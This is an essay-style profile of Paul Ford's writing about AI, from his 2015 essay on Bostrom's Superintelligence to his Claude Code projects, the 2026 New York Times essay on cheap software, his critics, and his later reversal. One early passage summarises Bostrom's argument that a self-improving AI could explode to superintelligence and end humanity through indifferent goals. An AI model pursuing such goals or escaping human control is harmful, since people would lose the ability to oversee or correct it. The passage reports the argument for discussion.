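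Each link is a snapshot, so an edited document needs a new link, and the old link still opens the old text. An author cannot revoke access from someone who has the link. The document stays off Tiny Little Office's server, but emailing the link also gives the contents to the email service. Longer documents make longer links, though text takes up fairly little space. A nine-slide presentation that Willison shows took up about one kilobyte before compression.

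Claude made that presentation. Tiny Little Office includes a file of instructions for AI agents on how to write its links, so an agent can produce a finished document without logging in or uploading anything. Willison liked the idea enough to have Claude Code build him a similar tool for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics.

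## How Ford came to write about AI

In February 2015, four months before "What Is Code?", MIT Technology Review published Ford's essay "Our Fear of Artificial Intelligence". It discusses *Superintelligence*, a book by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The book's title refers to a hypothetical machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

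Bostrom's argument starts with a computer that is worse than people at most things but good at programming and AI research. People built it and could presumably improve it, so it could improve itself. The improved version would be better at making improvements, and the next one better still. Bostrom calls this an intelligence explosion and thinks it could take a machine from modest ability to superintelligence in a short time. He considers human extinction a plausible default outcome. A goal that gave the machine no reason to keep people alive would be enough, even if the machine hated no one.

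In a Longreads (2015) extract, Ford contrasts the optimists with two famous worriers. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that advanced AI could end the human race because people could not compete with it. After reading Bostrom, Elon Musk tweeted that humans might be only the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then loads the main system. Musk later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on such risks.

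Cosmos' *Do we really need to worry about artificial intelligence?* called Ford's essay a reality check and took it to mean that there was nothing to worry about yet. On that reading, Ford's point was about timing, and Bostrom had a reply. He had told the same magazine that researchers were still a long way from turning ethics into algorithms, and that he wished there were less of a rush. If the work will take decades, even a distant danger is a reason to start. Part of Bostrom's premise has also become less hypothetical, since by late 2026 AI agents often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

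Ford's later pieces are mostly about AI products that people could already use. In a 2022 Wired column he wrote about image generators and artists, and in a 2024 one he called AI "a totally shameless technology". He also disliked how companies advertised it. In a piece for Aboard's newsletter that Jim Nielsen quotes, Ford argues that people have a profound desire to connect, and that technology companies work against it and are "commoditizing" connection when they write on people's behalf or make software that pretends to be human.

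### Claude Code and the college database

Ford was much more enthusiastic about AI that wrote software. According to Every's *Transcript* of his conversation with Dan Shipper, recorded just after Thanksgiving 2025, he kept a set of projects for testing new models. One used IPEDS, a federal database where every American college reports its majors, tuition and student body's make-up by race and gender. The data comes as Microsoft Access files with huge data dictionaries explaining what each column means. About a year earlier, a friend had asked Ford whether he could use AI to do something with it. Ford said that at an agency he would not have touched it without hundreds of thousands of dollars to pay a team of engineers. With Claude Code, he turned it into a website with charts and a search tool. He said the work "wasn't easy" and that he still had to know a lot.

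His account of building musical synthesizers shows what he had to know. He first asked Claude for an imitation of a Moog, and the result was only passable. So he collected books on digital signal processing, put them in a small database and told Claude to consult it whenever it had a question. Then he decided that Claude's own code was not good enough, so he had it list the best open-source audio libraries, build a new library from them and use only that. After five or six steps like these, which took days, he could get a copy of the TR-808, a well-known drum machine, in 20 minutes.

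Ford finished a smaller job faster at a Thanksgiving dinner, where a friend's father wanted a searchable index of a politician's newsletters for opposition research. Ford built and published one on his phone "between turkey and dessert". He told Shipper that it was easy to give instructions because he knew that sort of system very well. In all three cases an experienced programmer chose the method and Claude wrote the code. The cases are good evidence that Claude Code speeds up people like Ford, but weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with it. Ford said that "you can't put a civilian in front of that interface", though he also guessed that almost anyone could learn to build something meaningful in about two weeks.

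Ford was uneasy about the speed of the change. He said in the interview that he could no longer tell programmers in good faith to calm down. There were about 50 million of them in the world, and the main thing they sold had just lost much of its value. He had asked Claude for a "mild bearish" forecast of the consulting industry, with a short story about an employee at each firm. Claude predicted that McKinsey's revenue would fall from about $16 billion in 2024 to $4 billion in 2035, and invented a consultant who made partner in 2029, just as the firm began to shrink. Ford thought the figures were probably wrong but said he believed the general picture. Shipper pointed out that a slightly different prompt would have produced an equally convincing story in which the consultants prospered. Ford agreed, and called the forecast "a mirror of my anxiety".

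The exchange supports a complaint Ford made a few minutes later, that the greatest harm the AI companies had done was to make their models seem like people. He thought a language model translates, turning a question into something that looks like an answer, or a description into code. He would have preferred an interface closer to the log programmers keep of their changes, which would show what the model started with, what it did and what it has now, and would let the user go back. He admitted that this would probably not attract 700 million users. Shipper disagreed. He said people have a lifetime of practice with colleagues who are inconsistent or too eager to please, so they are better prepared for a chatbot than for code. That may be true of most conversations, but Ford had half believed a forecast that reflected his own mood, even though he understood how the models worked.

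Ford also wanted to know what had gone into the models, just as he wanted to know what is in his meat. He said that regulation and oversight were the only way to deal with the harms of the big technology companies, but that American society did not seem interested. He did not use AI for his own prose and said it was bad if "the robot thinks for you," though he thought AI was good for people who struggle to write formally.

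He was mostly dismissive of talk of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually taken to mean AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He said the people who used to announce it had gone quiet because there was so much money to be made. He joked that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised "AI Jesus" and delivered shopping. On whether the species would be all right, he said, "About as okay as we ever are." These passing jokes do not rebut Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on what Altman sells. In 2025 Ford worried instead about how much change people can stand.

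### What the $200 buys

In February 2026, Ford took his enthusiasm to a much larger audience with a New York Times essay, "The A.I. Disruption We've Been Waiting for Has Arrived". He wrote that Claude Code had been useful before, but since November it could run for an hour and produce whole websites and apps that were "flawed, but credible". He was using it to finish side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or longer, which meant perhaps half an hour of his own time a day and running Claude for an hour.

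Willison (2026) quotes Ford comparing the prices of the $25,000 website and the $350,000 data set, which was almost certainly the college database, with that of a Claude plan at $200 a month. Ford now did such work in the evenings and at weekends.

The comparison leaves out Ford's time, but his own figures allow a rough estimate of its value. The $350,000 was Postlight's 2021 rate for four people over four to six months, or 16 to 24 months of one person's work. That is $14,600 to $21,900 per person per month, or roughly $90 to $140 an hour. Half an hour a day is about 15 hours a month, so at those rates Ford was putting in $1,400 to $2,100 worth of labour each month, seven to ten times the cost of the subscription. If the data project had taken six months of such half-hours, the labour and the subscription together would still have cost less than $14,000, compared with Postlight's $350,000.

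A client who paid Postlight $350,000 also got months of testing, then maintenance, and somebody to answer the phone when the site broke, none of which Ford had to provide for a friend. Future Around & Find Out, a podcast that interviewed him in 2026, describes people admiring an app somebody made in a weekend and then looking for the catch, such as poor security. Ford calls this new kind of product "I can't believe it's not software!" He told Design Better that AI had made coding at Aboard very quick but had not sped up the thinking nearly as much.

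Another problem with treating $350,000 as money saved is that Ford's friend was presumably never going to spend it. Without Claude, the website would probably not exist. This makes the sum less impressive, but it supports Ford's larger argument, which he repeated on Aboard's blog. In a passage that Slashdot's *Has the AI Disruption Arrived* reprints, he says there are millions, maybe billions, of dashboards, reports and other small programs that people need for their jobs but cannot get a budget for, so they make do with spreadsheets. He had called this "latent software" in the interview with Shipper. A program that would fail a company's quality test may still be much better than a spreadsheet.

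Some of Slashdot's readers had found the same thing. One compared coding agents to Visual Basic 6, a Microsoft tool that let amateurs build Windows programs by dragging buttons onto a form. Professionals had sneered at it, but people who didn't call themselves programmers used it to make many useful utilities. The reader, who was not a professional programmer either, had got more done in three months with AI than in the year before.

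Other readers were scathing. One remembered a program from the 1980s that was supposed to write software from a description, and said it failed because few people can describe properly what software should do. Another had read Aboard's account of a dashboard it had built to comply with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, and asked how anyone would check that AI-written code never showed a record to the wrong person. A quick look at the finished app would not show this, because an app can seem perfect until it leaks something. The $350,000 price covered people whose job was to look for such faults.

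Several readers also doubted that Anthropic could keep charging $200 a month. One asked why the price would stay so low if the work was worth so much. Another replied that businesses would happily pay $5,000 a month. Even at that price, six months would cost $30,000, less than a tenth of what Postlight would have charged.

### Ford's commercial interest

Ford has a stake in the subject, because Aboard sells software that it builds with AI. Telling Times readers that AI has made software cheap is good publicity for such a company. One Slashdot reader titled a comment "Man selling software overstates its capabilities". Ftrain's 2025 archive includes an announcement of a webinar on vibe coding, and Ford half apologised to Shipper for "shilling".

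However, Ford told his readers that in about six months they could do many things that had taken him 20 years to learn, for a monthly fee paid to Anthropic. That is an odd way to advertise Aboard, since anyone who believed him had less reason to hire it. His commercial interest is a good reason to check his prices, which only he can vouch for, but it does not explain why he would say this.

### The objections and the screech

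Ford raised several objections to vibe coding himself. Elezea's *The A.I. Disruption Has Arrived, and It Sure Is Fun* (2026), a blog post named after another headline for the essay, quotes his list: data centres use billions of gallons of water a year for cooling, the code can be bad and insecure, the apps are often cookie-cutter, and the real value is in people. Ford called all of this "true and valid", but said he had been around too long to be convinced. People had once said that the web was not real software, that blogging was not publishing and that serious companies would never move to the cloud.

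That reply answers people who doubt that vibe coding will catch on, but not those who think it will catch on and waste water. Ford also cites only examples that succeeded. He had once defended the Semantic Web against its doubters too, and they were closer to right about how far it would spread.

Ford knew the essay would upset people close to him. "All of the people I love hate this stuff," he wrote, and all the people he hated loved it. He had told Shipper that about 80 percent of his feed on Bluesky, a social network, was people saying how much they hated the things he used all day. But he also saw charities and climate groups that shared those people's values and were impatient to use AI in their work.

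Ford described the response to the essay in Ftrain's *Leading thoughts*, a post that Willison quoted on 23 February. He says he wrote for the paper "with deep inner reluctance", but did so because he thought something big was coming and wanted ordinary people to be prepared. By his account, most readers were very nice, but a few dozen were not content to hate him quietly and needed "their screech". They got louder if he defended himself.

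Then he tells a story about visiting a small museum of farm equipment as a student. The man who ran it took the visitors to a pond and threw large mouldy flatbreads into a floating inner tube. What looked like a thousand slimy, eel-like fish rushed up to eat, so violently that some landed on top of the bread and could not get back into the water. "They're hungry," the man said, and the group went back inside to look at old shovels. Ford says that is how he feels about writing. His account of being shouted at is very funny, but he doesn't say what the angry readers had argued, and some of them may have had a point.

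Dave Karpf's *You Can't Make Me Vibecode*, written around the time of the February 2026 Super Bowl, makes a calmer case against Ford's hopes, though it does not mention him. Karpf goes back to a 1999 book in which the novelist Neal Stephenson compared Windows to a station wagon, Apple's system to a luxury sedan and the free operating system Linux to a free tank. The book convinced Karpf that he should learn Linux, but he never did. Linux went on to run much of the web, but most people's relationship with their computers stayed the same because they wanted convenience rather than the power Linux offered.

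Karpf expects coding agents to go the same way, transforming the software industry without turning the public into programmers. He asked his students if there was an app any of them would like to vibe code. After a silence, one said she would like a program to organise her wardrobe, like the one in the film *Clueless*, but then corrected herself and said she only wanted to download it, not make it.

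Her answer is awkward for Ford's claim that "you, or your cousin" could now do this work, but it fits his claim about missing software, because she did want a program that she didn't have. Somebody else could now make it for her more cheaply than before, which is roughly Aboard's business. Karpf had not tried Claude Code when he wrote the essay, and one classroom is a small sample. Still, Ford's best examples are his own, and he says he finds this sort of work fun, while most people have never wanted to spend their evenings working on a database.

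### "Why many shouldn't"

The February essay is most personal when Ford discusses his own profession. "The simple truth is that I am less valuable than I used to be," he wrote. He said this stung, but that it might be a good trade in the long term if people could finally get the software they deserved. On Aboard's blog, he said that the new power should be "in as many hands as possible".

By September he was less sure. In "A.I. Was Supposed to Give Us New Killer Apps. What Happened?", which Willison quoted on 12 September 2026, Ford writes that jobs like his had for a while looked "done for", but that the industry was slowly finding out that the most advanced software still needs people who think together and practise their own crafts. He grants that AI can write excellent code, but says that now everyone can code, "it's become clearer why many shouldn't." AI also lets people do "someone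 else's job badly", which he gives as part of the reason so many projects fail.

The two essays are partly about different things. In February Ford was defending small, rough programs that nobody would otherwise pay for, and in September he was writing about ambitious products. A clumsy expense tracker does little harm if one person uses it, but a team building something new needs a designer who will notice what the engineer has missed. Even so, "as many hands as possible" is hard to reconcile with "many shouldn't", and Ford had plainly changed his mind about the value of people like himself.

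Ford had foreseen part of the problem. In the conversation with Shipper, he described product managers building apps without engineers, engineers building them without product managers, and designers trying to publish their own. He said they were all happy to be rid of one another and each expected to keep the profits. The September essay also suits his company better than the February one did, since Aboard charges for people who work with the client as well as for software. Ford likes to call himself a "fun Cassandra", after the priestess in Greek myth whose warnings nobody believed. Seven months after warning programmers, himself included, that they were losing their value, he told them the warning had gone too far.
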